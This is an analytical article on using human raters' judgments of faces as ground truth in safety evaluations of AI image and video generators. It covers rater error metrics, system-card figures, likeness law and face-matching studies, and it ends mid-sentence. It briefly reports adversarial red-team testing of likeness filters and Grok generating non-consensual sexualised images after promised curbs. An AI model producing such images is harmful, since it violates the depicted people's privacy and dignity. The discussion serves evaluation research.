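# Human Raters' Face Judgments as Ground Truth in Safety Evaluations About Real People

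## Where do human judgments enter safety tests about real people?

Image and video generators can convincingly depict real people, and developers, journalists and researchers test how readily a system does so when it should not. An identity-harm evaluation is a test of whether an AI system produces, or fails to block, content that depicts a real, identifiable person without permission or in a harmful way.

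A tester might ask an image model for a photograph of a well-known actor being arrested. The model returns a picture of a man in handcuffs who somewhat resembles the actor. The jaw and hairline are right, but the eyes are off and he looks ten years too young. The safeguard has failed if the picture shows the actor, but if it shows some generic handsome man, the safeguard has worked, or perhaps the model is just bad at drawing this actor. The tester has to decide whether the picture shows the actor and mark pass or fail, and that judgment becomes a data point.

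The tester is acting as a rater, a person who labels images for an evaluation. The safeguard under test is a likeness filter, which is anything developers install to stop a system from producing or showing images of particular real people. It may check the prompt, an uploaded photo or the finished picture. Evaluators score the filter against a reference standard, the set of labels they treat as correct. When they assume those labels are error-free, they call them "ground truth", but it is far from clear that judgments about faces deserve that name.

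### Labelling, checking and auditing

Human judgment enters these tests in three places. The most obvious is the labelling of test outputs, as with the actor. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) reported a similar test for NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation. They found that Nano Banana Pro, then Google's newest image model, produced images advancing all 30 of the false claims they tried, some of them about politicians. That result depends on deciding, for each image, whether it advances the claim. When the claim is about a politician, this will often include deciding whether the image shows that politician.

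Human judgments also enter indirectly, when there are too many pictures to label by hand and a developer uses software instead. The developer has an AI model grade the pictures, or computes an identity score, which is the similarity that face-recognition software finds between two faces. To justify this, researchers can give a sample of the same pictures to human raters and report how often the software agrees with them. The main results then include only the automatic scores, but those scores are still justified by their agreement with the raters. If nobody runs the comparison, it is unclear why the scores should be trusted.

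Some audits examine content that is already in circulation. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found xAI's chatbot Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images per hour. An auditor counting such images has no test prompt to refer to, only the image and whatever surrounds it online. To count an image, a person or an automated system has to decide that the woman in it is a real person.

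xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced measures against edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Reuters then tried the system out. As Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*, summarised the test, nine reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves or colleagues, and Grok went on generating sexualised images. This design avoids most of the trouble with the actor. The reporters knew whose photos they had uploaded, so they had the image's provenance: the record of how it was made, including the source photo, the prompt and the edits. Provenance settles who was in the source photo. It does not quite settle whether the person in the output is still recognisable,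 though for an edit that leaves the face alone there is little room for doubt.

### Four questions about a face

A rater with a face on the screen could be answering any of these:

- Is this image real or synthetic?
- Do these two images show the same person?
- Who is this?
- How alike are these two faces?

Whether an image is synthetic and whom it depicts are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse, and a result about one can look like evidence about the other. Whether an image is synthetic depends on how it was made. In a laboratory test, the tester knows the answer in advance, having watched the model produce the picture. A rater could be very good at spotting synthetic faces without knowing whose face is shown, and an entirely synthetic picture can be unmistakably of a particular senator. So a finding that people cannot tell AI-generated faces from photographs is evidence about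 deception, but hardly any evidence about whether the same people could correctly identify the person shown.

An auditor of found content needs to know where an image came from, since a genuine photograph is not a deepfake. Watermarks and origin metadata like those described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* show that a machine made the picture, but they don't identify the person in it.

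Raters in an identity-harm evaluation judge whose face an output shows, and their task depends on whether they have a reference photo. With a photo of an actor beside the output, the rater does a matching task, deciding whether both show the same person. Without one, the rater does a naming task, identifying the face from memory. A rater who has never seen the actor can attempt the matching task but cannot do the naming task. For a private individual in an image found online, the auditor may be able to do neither, because there is no reference photo and the auditor has no memory of the face. The label then depends on the caption, the account that posted the image, or a source photo if one turns up.

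Similarity comes in degrees, but a test result has to be yes or no. The man in handcuffs looks somewhat like the actor, so somebody has to choose how close the resemblance must be for the picture to count as a picture of the actor. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) leave that choice to the audience. After reviewing court cases, they conclude that "a consensus of viewers" defines likeness, which raises the awkward question of whether a true answer exists apart from what viewers think.

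### Counting a rater's errors

In a hypothetical example, a test yields 200 pictures, and we know for certain that 50 show the actor and 150 do not. Two raters label all of them.

| Reference standard | Rater A: "the actor" | Rater A: "not the actor" | Rater B: "the actor" | Rater B: "not the actor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the actor (50) | 40 | 10 | 47 | 3 |
| Does not (150) | 15 | 135 | 43 | 107 |

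Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a rater marks as positive. Rater A finds 40 of 50, or 80%, and rater B finds 94%. Engineers call this recall, and psychologists call it the hit rate. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a rater marks as negative. Rater A marks 135 of 150 as negative, or 90%, and rater B marks 107 of 150, or about 71%. The false-alarm rate is one minus specificity.

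Raters A and B are about equally good at telling the cases apart by one reasonable measure, d′ (d-prime), which psychologists calculate from the two rates. Both score about 2.1. They differ in response bias, a general leaning towards one answer. B is more willing to say "that's him", so A reports 55 failures and B reports 90 from the same 200 pictures.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would give. A agrees with the reference standard on 175 of the 200 pictures, or 87.5%. But the reference standard marks 25% of pictures as the actor and A marks 27.5%, and two labellers who handed out labels at those rates without looking at anything would still agree about 61% of the time. Kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was available above chance:

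κ = (0.875 − 0.6125) / (1 − 0.6125) ≈ 0.68

For B, the same calculation gives about 0.52. The correction is useful when true cases are rare. If only 10 of the 200 pictures showed the actor, a rater who always answered "not the actor" would agree with the reference standard on 95% of them but have a kappa of 0.

Researchers usually compute kappa between two raters, without a certified answer to check them against. A high value then means that the raters agree, but they could both be making the same mistakes.

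All of these measures also apply to filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports a test with 3,112 prompts written to provoke policy violations of every kind. An automated grader judged 685 of the resulting images to be violations, and the safeguards caught 658 of those, a sensitivity of 96.1%. In the mode where the model reasons before drawing, they caught 406 of 464 violations, or 87.5%.

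The reference standard in both figures is the grader's consensus over ten judgments, and OpenAI reports no comparison between that consensus and human labels. Repeating the judgment reduces the grader's random errors but doesn't correct consistent ones. For example, if neither the grader nor the filter can identify a provincial mayor, a compromising picture of that mayor would be labeled safe and would not appear among the 27 misses. Such label errors can raise or lower a filter's measured performance.

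### What developers publish

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. In the launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI said that people were making more than 3 billion images a week with its image tools and that the new model better preserves the subjects of users' reference photos. In the system card (the developer's description of a model's risks, tests and safeguards), OpenAI acknowledged that, without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people.

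OpenAI tested the whole system, including its safeguards, with prompts designed to produce violations, and used automated policy labels to sort the outcomes into nine categories. Likeness has no category of its own. "Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" fall under "Other", together with religious figures, religious satire, jailbreak attempts and image-based requests. For the main model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 74.5% of prompts in this category led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked another 23.9%, and 1.64% led to an unsafe image being shown. The rate of unsafe images shown was 1.53% for the faster Flare model and 2.08% for the older Images 2.0, and the differences were not statistically significant.

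The 1.64% figure cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for real people. OpenAI does not give the mix of prompts in "Other", so the failures might all involve religious satire, or most might involve real faces. Real people could also appear under "Sexual" and "Political", which have their own rows. Multiplying the figure by 3 billion images a week would not give a meaningful estimate either, because the prompts were adversarial by design and OpenAI warns that the results do not reflect ordinary traffic. The company also acknowledges that "automated policy labels may contain errors", but does not estimate how many.

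The most important omission here is how the system recognises a real person. The safeguards check the prompt, any uploaded image and the finished picture. A name in the prompt identifies the person the user wants, but the finished picture contains only a face. OpenAI does not explain whether the checker compares that face with stored faces, relies on a large model's knowledge of famous people, or infers the identity from the request. It also does not explain how identity was determined for the labels used in scoring. If those labels are based on the request, they record what the user asked for rather than what the picture shows, and the man in handcuffs counts as the actor even if the resemblance is poor.

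OpenAI has been more specific once, in the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) for its video generator, which has a separate row for adult nudity and sexual content "with use of likeness". The safeguards blocked 98.40% of the unsafe videos in that row and let through 97.60% of the benign ones, which are in effect a sensitivity and a specificity. Without use of likeness, the figures were 96.04% and 96.20%. To get these figures, OpenAI ran adversarial prompts through a version of the model without the usual refusals, had the outputs graded, and turned the result into an automated test. OpenAI does not say who or what decided that a video used somebody's likeness. I would not read the 98.40% as a measure of recognition, since a classifier that blocked nudity without recognising anyone could score just as well.

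Much of Sora's protection worked without recognising a face. At launch, OpenAI blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through the cameo feature, and did not support text-to-video generation of public figures. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could also upload photos of family and friends after attesting that those people had consented. Such an attestation is evidence about permission, but it relies on the user's honesty. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, so the one separate likeness figure describes the safeguards of a discontinued service.

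Microsoft's 2026 model cards give less detail. The *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), published in March, lists depictions of public figures as a common risk and describes red teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to make a system misbehave, across eight unnamed harm categories. It reports the outcome only as a significant fall in the number of findings. September's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) again lists public figures as a risk and describes safety performance as broadly consistent with the previous version, but gives no figures. Both cards do include human raters, who choose the picture they prefer. Microsoft is more open about likeness in its marketing. *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* advertises that the model keeps a face recognisable through changes of pose, expression and viewpoint.

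Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the February card for Nano Banana 2, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), from June, follow a similar pattern. Human raters compared outputs side by side, and the company converted their preferences into Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess. One scored skill is "Character Editing", which presumably rewards keeping a person recognisable. Nano Banana 2 scores 1044 ± 6 on it in the June card. The safety sections mention human red teaming and list six kinds of prohibited content, including harassment and sexually explicit material. The list doesn't include likeness, and the sections report no results for it.

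Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the May card for a video model, has no likeness results either, though Google held back the model's ability to change what people say in existing footage. Newer versions of these products are already in use. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the card for Nano Banana 2.1 to 6 October 2026 and the one for Omni 1.2 Flash to 5 November. Gangwar's *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026) reports that Google began moving its Pics image editor to Nano Banana 2.1 on 16 November.

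## Is there a true answer to whom a generated face shows?

Whether two photographs show the same person depends on who was photographed, not on what viewers think. If the same man sat for both and all ten viewers say they show different men, all ten are wrong. Psychologists who test face matching rely on this. They photograph the sitters themselves or obtain pictures of people whose identities they know, so they have the correct answers before testing begins.

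No one posed for the generated picture of the actor in handcuffs, so we can't decide whether it shows him by checking who was in front of the camera. If someone says a generated face shows a particular woman, they could mean that her photo or name was used to make it, that its measurements are close to those of her face, that people who know her would recognise her, or that the general public would. Usually all of these are true or none are, but an evaluator has to choose among them because in the hard cases only some are true.

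### Four definitions on four cases

Consider these cases:

- A man uploads a holiday photo of a colleague, a private person, and has an app undress her. The app leaves her face alone.
- A user types a celebrity's name and gets a poor likeness.
- A user asks for a nurse at a bus stop, and the nurse happens to look exactly like a real woman whom nobody requested.
- A user puts one woman's face into a video of another. The eyes, nose and mouth come from the first woman (the donor), while the hair and jaw still belong to the woman in the original video.

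| Does the picture show her? | Provenance | Identity score | People who know her | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photo of a private person | Yes | Yes, given a reference photo | Yes | No |
| Poor likeness of a celebrity | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Some will say yes, more with a caption |
| Accidental lookalike | No | Yes | Yes | Only if she is famous |
| Face swap | Both women | Probably the donor | Could be either woman | Only if one of them is famous |

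Provenance is the closest equivalent to the fact of who was photographed, because it concerns the past and viewers can't change it. A tester who has kept the prompts and uploads can also establish it easily. But, like labels based on the request, labels based on provenance make a model that cannot draw a celebrity look as dangerous as one that draws him perfectly.

Provenance also misses the lookalike. Bariach and colleagues imagine a user who types only "person" and gets a defamatory picture of somebody well known. They use "indexical sufficiency" to mean a model's capacity to produce a particular person's likeness from what it learned in training, without a reference photo. If the nurse's photos were in the training data, the resemblance may not be a coincidence, but a log of prompts and uploads would not show the connection.

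An identity score is attractive because anyone with the same software and reference photo can recompute it. The software makes errors, but using its score as a definition has a deeper problem. A high score for two photographs is evidence that they show the same person, and that conclusion can be wrong, as it might be with identical twins. If the score *defines* whom a generated face shows, the conclusion can't be wrong, and only the choice of threshold is open to dispute.

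Defining whom a face shows by public recognition fails in the case that matters most, that of a private person. The public has never seen the colleague in the holiday photo, so by this definition the undressed picture doesn't show her. The definition works fairly well for a celebrity, because a large part of the public knows his face.

The remaining definition, recognition by people who know her, gives sensible results for the private person and the lookalike, but it has a practical problem that the other definitions don't. To find out whether a victim's friends recognise her in a sexual image, someone has to show it to them, which is a large part of the harm the evaluation is supposed to measure. Evaluators can realistically use this definition only with volunteers, or with harmless pictures made by the same system.

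The face swap is awkward under every definition because two women have a claim, one having lost control of her face and the other of her body. A person can also be identified without their face. Bariach and colleagues describe a lawsuit against the rapper Cardi B by a man whose back tattoos appeared on a model on her album cover, with the model's face out of view. The court left the jury to decide whether he was "sufficiently identifiable". A rater asked "is this her?" about a face swap will pick one of the women without saying which, so a careful evaluator would ask about each separately.

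### Does recognition make it true?

The best argument for letting people decide whom a generated face shows is that the harm depends on people recognising someone. Suppose a teacher loses her job over a fake picture because parents and colleagues see her in it. If nobody had recognised her, the picture would not have changed her reputation. On this view, viewers' recognition is part of what makes it a damaging picture of *her*, rather than a measurement of a separate fact about the picture, so a better instrument could not replace their judgment.

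Courts have mostly decided whom a picture shows by considering how viewers would see it. In several of the American cases that Bariach and colleagues review, judges asked how likely viewers were to confuse the person in the picture with the person suing. The review ends by defining a likeness as something that "sufficiently identifies a person" and is likely to leave viewers uncertain whether it represents that person. Courts can also consider much besides the face. When the coffee company Nespresso complained that an Israeli competitor had hired an actor resembling George Clooney, the Israeli Supreme Court held that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness, because the advertisement was meant to ridicule and not to imitate. A rater who sees only a cropped face has none of that context.

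But recognition doesn't settle who is in a picture. If parents mistook a genuine photo of a lookalike for the teacher and she lost her job, the harm would be the same, but nobody would conclude that the photo was of her. Recognition is enough to cause this kind of harm, so it may be all an evaluator needs to measure if a test is meant to estimate harm to reputation. The result should then be described as a rate of recognition.

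Bariach and colleagues place most harms at the point where somebody distributes an image, but they consider making some sexual images an invasion of sexual privacy in itself. The man with the holiday photo has used his colleague for his own gratification even if he never shows the result to anyone. The picture is connected to her because he uploaded her photo. Provenance is therefore the better definition of whom such a picture shows, and a test of an undressing app has little need for raters to judge the face.

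Even where recognition matters, the argument supports the judgment of particular people. The teacher's job depends on what parents, pupils and colleagues see, and a contractor who labels pictures and has never met her is not one of them. If he labels the picture "different woman", he is predicting what other people would see. His label is a measurement with an error rate, and it doesn't make the picture any less harmful.

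The gap is narrower for celebrities. A rater who has watched an actor's films belongs to the audience whose recognition counts, so his answer contributes a little to the true answer. But if 70% of the people who know the actor recognise him in the picture, a single rater can still only answer yes or no. Defined this way, the truth is the proportion of a stated group who recognise the actor when they see the picture in a stated setting, and somebody still has to decide what proportion is enough to say the picture shows him. The setting matters because a poor likeness under a headline with the actor's name will persuade people who would have scrolled past the face alone.

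### Asking people who know the sitters

Recognition by acquaintances can be measured. In *Avatars with faces of real people*, Fysh, Trifonova and colleagues (2021) photographed 120 people, scanned their heads with a handheld 3D scanner and fitted the scans to animated bodies to make realistic figures for virtual-reality experiments. They didn't use a generative model, but the avatars are synthetic pictures of known origin, so they fall somewhere between a photograph and the output of an image generator.

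For the first study, the researchers recruited 15 current and former staff of the psychology school at the University of Kent, who would know some of the sitters. Over a video call, each participant watched the avatars walk one by one into a virtual room and wait. Recognising an avatar counted only if the participant gave a name or a fact unique to that person. Participants did the same with passport-style photographs, and the researchers varied which task came first. Finally, the participants went through a list of all the names and said whom they knew, which was 44.5 of the 120 people on average.

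Of the people they knew, participants recognised 91.9% from photographs and 87.6% from avatars. They recognised 86% from both, about 5% from the photograph alone and 1% from the avatar alone. That leaves 7% or 8% they recognised from neither.

The last figure shows that acquaintances are an imperfect reference standard. Participants failed to recognise about one in twelve clear, front-facing photographs of people they said they knew, so a friend's failure to name the person doesn't prove that a picture shows someone else. It is better to compare the recognition rate for synthetic pictures with the rate for photographs of the same people. Of the sitters whom participants recognised from the photograph, they also recognised about 94% as avatars.

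Fysh and colleagues caution that high recognition is only weak evidence that the avatars are faithful copies, because people are very good at recognising familiar faces even in badly degraded pictures. The viewers may have filled in details the scan lost. The researchers therefore also computed distances between faces and found a correlation of 0.64 between the distances among the photographs and those among the avatars. People who looked alike in photographs thus tended to look alike as avatars, which supports the avatars' accuracy without relying on anyone's memory. For an identity-harm evaluation, though, viewers' ability to fill in gaps isn't a problem, because a flawed fake can still harm someone whose friends recognise them in it.

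A more serious limit is that the percentages cover only people the participants knew, so they measure only sensitivity. An evaluator worried about accidental lookalikes would need the false-positive rate, which is how often participants mistook a stranger's avatar for a colleague's. The participants could probably also guess that colleagues would be among the faces, which makes recognition easier than it would be for someone who comes across a picture online.

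The second study gives some idea of how people who *don't* know the sitter compare. Twenty other staff members saw 80 pairs, each an avatar beside a photograph, and judged whether both showed the same person. Half did. The researchers then split each participant's answers by whether the participant knew anyone in the pair:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, correctly accepted | 98.6% | 96.9% |
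| Different people, wrongly accepted | 9.2% | 15.8% |

Participants did better overall with people they knew, whom they had seen in many conditions. They also leaned further towards "same person" when the faces were unfamiliar. Familiarity seemed to matter more for pairs of different people than for matching pairs, but the statistical test did not confirm this. The matching pairs were unusually easy because the researchers had taken each photograph only minutes before the scan. If raters in a safety test also lean towards "same person", they will mark some generic faces as pictures of the actor, and the safeguard will look worse than it is.

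### Whose eyes the law assumes

The U.S. Congress also had to define depiction in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish intimate images of an "identifiable individual" without consent. The definition requires that the individual appear in the image "in whole or in part" and that her "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", such as a unique birthmark, be displayed, but it does not mention a viewer.

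Under the Act, a fake is a "digital forgery" only if a "reasonable person" would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". This mostly tests whether the picture looks real, but the words "of the individual" make identity part of the test too. Nobody can judge whether a picture would pass for a genuine photo of someone without some idea of what that person looks like, and Congress did not specify whether the reasonable person has met the individual or has a photo to compare. This hardly matters for the undressed colleague. It could decide a case about an intimate picture that is a poor likeness of a celebrity, because a stranger would see a convincing photo of some man, while a fan would see at once that it isn't him.

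Congress treated harm as a separate element. When the victim of a forgery is an adult, the publisher must have intended harm or the publication must have caused it, and the harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. Reputational harm generally requires other people to recognise her, but she can suffer psychological harm even if only she recognises herself.

The Act's removal procedure relies on the depicted person to recognise herself. She, or someone she authorises, sends the platform a signed request, and the platform must remove the image within 48 hours of receiving a valid one. Platforms had until May 2026 to set this up. No panel of strangers has to agree beforehand that the face is hers, and a platform that removes an image in good faith on apparent evidence of unlawful publication is protected even if the image turns out to be lawful. This seems sensible for an urgent remedy,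 since the victim knows her own face and a wrongful removal does comparatively little harm. Removal requests would be a poor way to score a filter, however, because victims report only the images they find.

The EU AI Act's definition of "deep fake" depends on resemblance and apparent authenticity, not identity. It covers images, audio and video that AI has made or altered if they resemble "existing" people, things, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In guidelines adopted in July 2026, the European Commission (2026) assigned the two conditions to different viewers. The professional user of the AI system judges resemblance through an "objective comparison" of distinctive features, among other things. Whether the content appears authentic depends on the audience this user can reasonably foresee. The Commission expressly rejected a hypothetical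 "average" person as the standard, and if children or elderly people are likely to see the content, it may be enough that it would fool them.

The Commission also reads "existing" so broadly that it includes people who could plausibly exist. On that reading, the generic handsome man in handcuffs can be a deep fake even though the image shows no real person, and a rater could apply the definition correctly without identifying anyone. Labels produced by applying this definition therefore can't serve as a reference standard for likeness. The reading may not last, since the guidelines are non-binding and, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

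A newer European rule is much closer to what identity-harm evaluations test. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the rules, says that a depiction can be realistic whether or not it "fully corresponds to the actual voice or appearance of the depicted person". A poor likeness can therefore fall under the ban, but then something other than a matching face has to make someone "the depicted person". The recital doesn't specify what that is, and it doesn't mention a viewer. An uploaded photo or a name in the prompt would be the obvious candidates.

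National likeness laws may lean further towards provenance. Cyprus adopted one in March 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* describes it as a right against deepfake "imitations" of anyone's physical characteristics, lasting until fifty years after death. The law borrows the AI Act's definition of a deep fake, but the Commission's broad reading of "existing" would fit badly here, because a right needs a holder and a plausible but nonexistent person cannot sue. Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, proposed a similar law in October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). An earlier Danish draft, quoted in Dennemeyer's *A new sense of self*, covered "realistic digitally generated imitations" of a person's characteristics. In ordinary usage an imitation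 copies someone in particular, so such a law might not cover the nurse who resembles a generated face by accident, however many of her friends recognise her in it.

The EU ban gives developers a new reason to settle on a definition. If a system isn't intended for intimate images but foreseeably and reproducibly produces them, its provider needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The EU recital defines adequate safeguards as state-of-the-art ones that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. To demonstrate this, providers need a test, and someone has to label which outputs show an identifiable person. For edits of uploaded photos, providers can mostly rely on the record of the upload. For pictures made from text alone, they may well ask raters who have never seen the person to compare an output with a reference photo, so the labels would depend on how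 well people can match unfamiliar faces.

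## How accurately do people match strangers' faces, and how much do they differ?

Even in tests designed to make matching strangers' faces easy, viewers can get 10% to 20% of the answers wrong, according to *Differences between and within individuals, and subprocesses of face cognition* (Fysh, Stacchi and Ramon, 2020). *Individual differences and the multidimensional nature of face perception* (White and Burton, 2022) reports that error rates of 20% to 30% are common when the two photographs come from different occasions, even if both are sharp and well lit. Differences between people matter more to an evaluator than these averages. Scores on the same test range from no better than chance to perfect.

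### Line-ups and pairs

In an influential early version of the task, Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999), in *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, showed viewers a stranger's face from high-quality video with a line-up of ten photographs. Viewers had to pick out the same person or say that he was absent. They made errors on about 30% of the line-ups, even though the photographs were good and dated from the same day as the video. They did worse when the pose or expression differed between the video and the photographs. In a second experiment, viewers still made many errors even though the target was in every line-up. Replaying a short clip of the target as often as they liked helped only slightly.

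Most later tests use pairs, which are closer to what a rater does when comparing a generated picture with a reference photo side by side. The best known is the Glasgow Face Matching Test, or GFMT (Burton, White and McNeill, 2010, *The glasgow face matching test*). It has 168 pairs of full-face portraits, and the portraits in a matching pair were taken minutes apart with different cameras. Researchers usually give a short form with the 40 hardest pairs, half of them matching. It has no time limit and doesn't require memory. When Noyes, Hill and O'Toole (2018), in *Face recognition ability does not predict person identification performance*, gave the short form to 90 students, the average was 82%, close to the published norm of 81.3%. Guessing would give 50%.

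Average scores on the GFMT have since gradually risen, often to just under 90%. White, Guilbert and colleagues (2022), in *GFMT2*, suspect that some participants had already seen the items, many of which have appeared in research papers, and that people now know the task is hard and take more care. They built a harder replacement from the same collection of faces. For the mismatched pairs, they used face-recognition software to find the four faces most similar to each person's, then used similarity ratings from online workers to select close lookalikes. Every pair combines a standard portrait with a picture in which the head is turned, the person is talking or making an expression, or the camera is farther away.

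This produced 300 pairs, from which the researchers chose 80 for the main short form. They dropped any pair that more than 85% of people got right and preferred pairs that predicted a person's performance on the rest of the test. A sample of 108 online workers then averaged 75.0% correct, midway between guessing and a perfect score.

That average depends partly on which pairs were selected. From the same faces, White and colleagues also assembled an easier 40-pair version, on which people got 82.7% right, and a harder one, on which they got 67.5%. There is no single human error rate for matching faces, so an evaluator cannot apply the 75% to pictures of the actor in handcuffs.

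The Kent Face Matching Test uses less uniform photographs. Each pair combines a laboratory portrait with a student ID photo, for which the student chose the lighting, pose and expression. In matching pairs, the ID photo is several months older than the portrait. The long version has 200 matching pairs and only 20 mismatched ones.

The Glasgow tests are internally consistent. Cronbach's alpha approaches 1 when all the items in a test rank people in much the same way. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018) reports an alpha of 0.91 for the GFMT, and the short form of the GFMT2 has an alpha of 0.94.

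### The passport officers

These results come from students and online workers, who had no particular reason to be good at the task. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, therefore tested people who match faces for a living. Across three tests, 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office took part, with an average of more than eight years in the job.

In the first test, 30 officers sat at their own desks on a normal working day while 34 students, acting as applicants, went from desk to desk. Each student handed over a card with a code number. The officer typed the number into a laptop, which displayed either a photo of that student, only a few days old, or a photo of another student who looked similar. The students could not see the screen, so their behaviour could not reveal which photo it showed. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the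 photo was valid.

The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photos and wrongly accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else. Real fraud would probably be harder to spot. Passport photos can be years old, and the researchers had to pick each impostor from a varied group of just 17 students of the same sex. Someone who wants to travel on another person's passport can look for a closer match or change their own appearance.

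Two years later, the researchers collected new photos from 21 of the students and compared 27 officers with 38 psychology-study volunteers from a university. Each participant judged 84 pairs at their own pace. Each pair combined a new photo with either a two-year-old photo or one from a student's current official ID. Across both groups, participants accepted only 70.9% of the matching pairs but rejected 89.4% of the mismatching ones. The officers were no more accurate overall, although they did slightly better in one of the four conditions, matching pairs that included an official ID photo. They also took much longer to decide.

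Thirty officers also took the short GFMT and averaged 79.2%, which does not differ significantly from the norm for the general population. This comparison puts the officers at a slight disadvantage, because they saw each pair for six seconds on a projector screen and the test normally has no time limit. But the officers also did no better than the volunteers in the second test, who had no such advantage over them.

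Length of service did not predict accuracy on any of the three tests. Nearly all the officers had taken a short course on comparing faces part by part, but it doesn't seem to have helped. White and colleagues point out that passport officers rarely find out whether a decision was right, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. A contractor who labels generated pictures has the same problem if his labels are the reference standard, because there is no independent answer to check them against.

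Some officers got everything right, and others scored below 70%. Part of this difference was luck, since each officer made only about 27 decisions in the live test. Even if every officer had a true accuracy of 90%, chance would produce a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. But on the GFMT, the officers' scores had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, more than the roughly 6 that chance would produce.

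The Sydney result has also been found elsewhere, but not in every comparison. White and Burton cite a meta-analysis in which professionals and the general public were equally accurate in 40% of 29 comparisons. Some specialists, notably forensic face examiners, outperform the public.

### Why strangers' photographs are hard to compare

Two photographs of the same person can differ because of the lighting, lens, head angle or expression, or because they were taken ten years apart. A viewer who has never seen the person before must judge from the two pictures alone whether such causes explain all the differences or the faces are also different. If the nose looks broader in one picture, the viewer can't tell whether it is a different nose or the camera was closer.

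Someone who knows a face has an advantage in matching it. White and Burton describe getting to know a face as experiencing the range of ways it can vary, and each face varies in its own way. A fan has seen an actor tired, laughing, badly lit and twenty years younger, so she knows which differences to ignore.

The data from the GFMT2 show how much the type of variation matters. Before choosing the final items, White and colleagues had 320 online workers judge the pool of 300 pairs, with 50 pairs for each worker:

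| What changed between the two pictures | Same person, correctly accepted | Different people, correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of the head | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Speech or expression | 80.3% | 78.2% |
| Distance from the camera | 66.6% | 74.1% |

Moving the camera changes the apparent shape of a face, even when the pictures are scaled to the same size, and also lowers the resolution somewhat. Viewers mistook these changes for signs of a different face and rejected a third of the true matches. When the head was turned, they more often made the opposite error, accepting over a quarter of the lookalikes.

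Ageing makes matching even harder. In the Yearbook Test, people match faces across a gap of about 25 years. The 181 viewers in *Normative data for two challenging tests of face matching under ecological conditions* found an average of 8.8 matches out of 35. Ageing may also explain why participants in the second passport test rejected so many true matches. White and colleagues note that an ID photo comes to look less like its owner over the years without coming to look more like anyone else.

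Viewers apparently match strangers' faces by judging how alike the pictures look. Fysh and Bindemann (2022), in *Understanding face matching*, had 71 students decide whether each of 60 pairs made from the Kent images showed the same person, and then rate each pair's similarity from 1 to 7. The more alike a matching pair looked, the more students got it right, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.88 in two sets of pairs. For mismatching pairs, the correlation was −0.79. Students therefore made mistakes mostly when one person's photos looked different or two people's looked alike, as one would expect if resemblance was all they could use.

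Students also differed in how similar they found the same pair. Those who correctly accepted a matching pair rated its similarity at about 5.6 on average, and those who rejected it rated it at about 4.6. This evidence is limited because the students rated each pair after giving their verdict and may have been justifying it. But White and Burton also report that people disagree about which pictures of an unfamiliar face look most alike. Two raters who label the man in handcuffs differently may therefore see different amounts of resemblance, rather than apply different standards to the same resemblance.

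### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Fysh and Bindemann found that students who were good at accepting true matches were not better at rejecting false ones. Students who did well on one set of matching pairs tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.68), but slightly worse on the mismatching pairs (correlations −0.28 and −0.25). The researchers also found no reliable relationship across faces. A face that was easy to match with another photo of the same person was not noticeably easier to tell apart from a lookalike, though with so few faces in the experiment, they could have missed a modest relationship.

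The published norms for the GFMT2 imply the same trade-off. Among the 108 workers, scores had a standard deviation of 17.1 points on matching pairs and 19.7 on mismatching pairs. The overall score is the average of the two, so if they were unrelated its standard deviation would be

√(17.1² + 19.7²) / 2 ≈ 13.0

The actual figure is 10.0. It is lower because people who do better on one kind of pair tend to do worse on the other. The implied correlation is about −0.4.

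Response bias is the most likely explanation, because a tendency to answer "same" raises accuracy on matching pairs and lowers it on mismatching ones. Psychologists measure this bias with a number called the criterion, which is zero for someone with no preference and, in this test, negative for someone who favours "same". The workers' average criterion was −0.17, a mild preference for "same", with a standard deviation of 0.60.

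That standard deviation is large. Imagine two workers with exactly average ability (a d′ of 1.68), one of whom is a standard deviation more inclined than average to say "same" and the other a standard deviation less. Under the usual statistical model, their answers would look like this:

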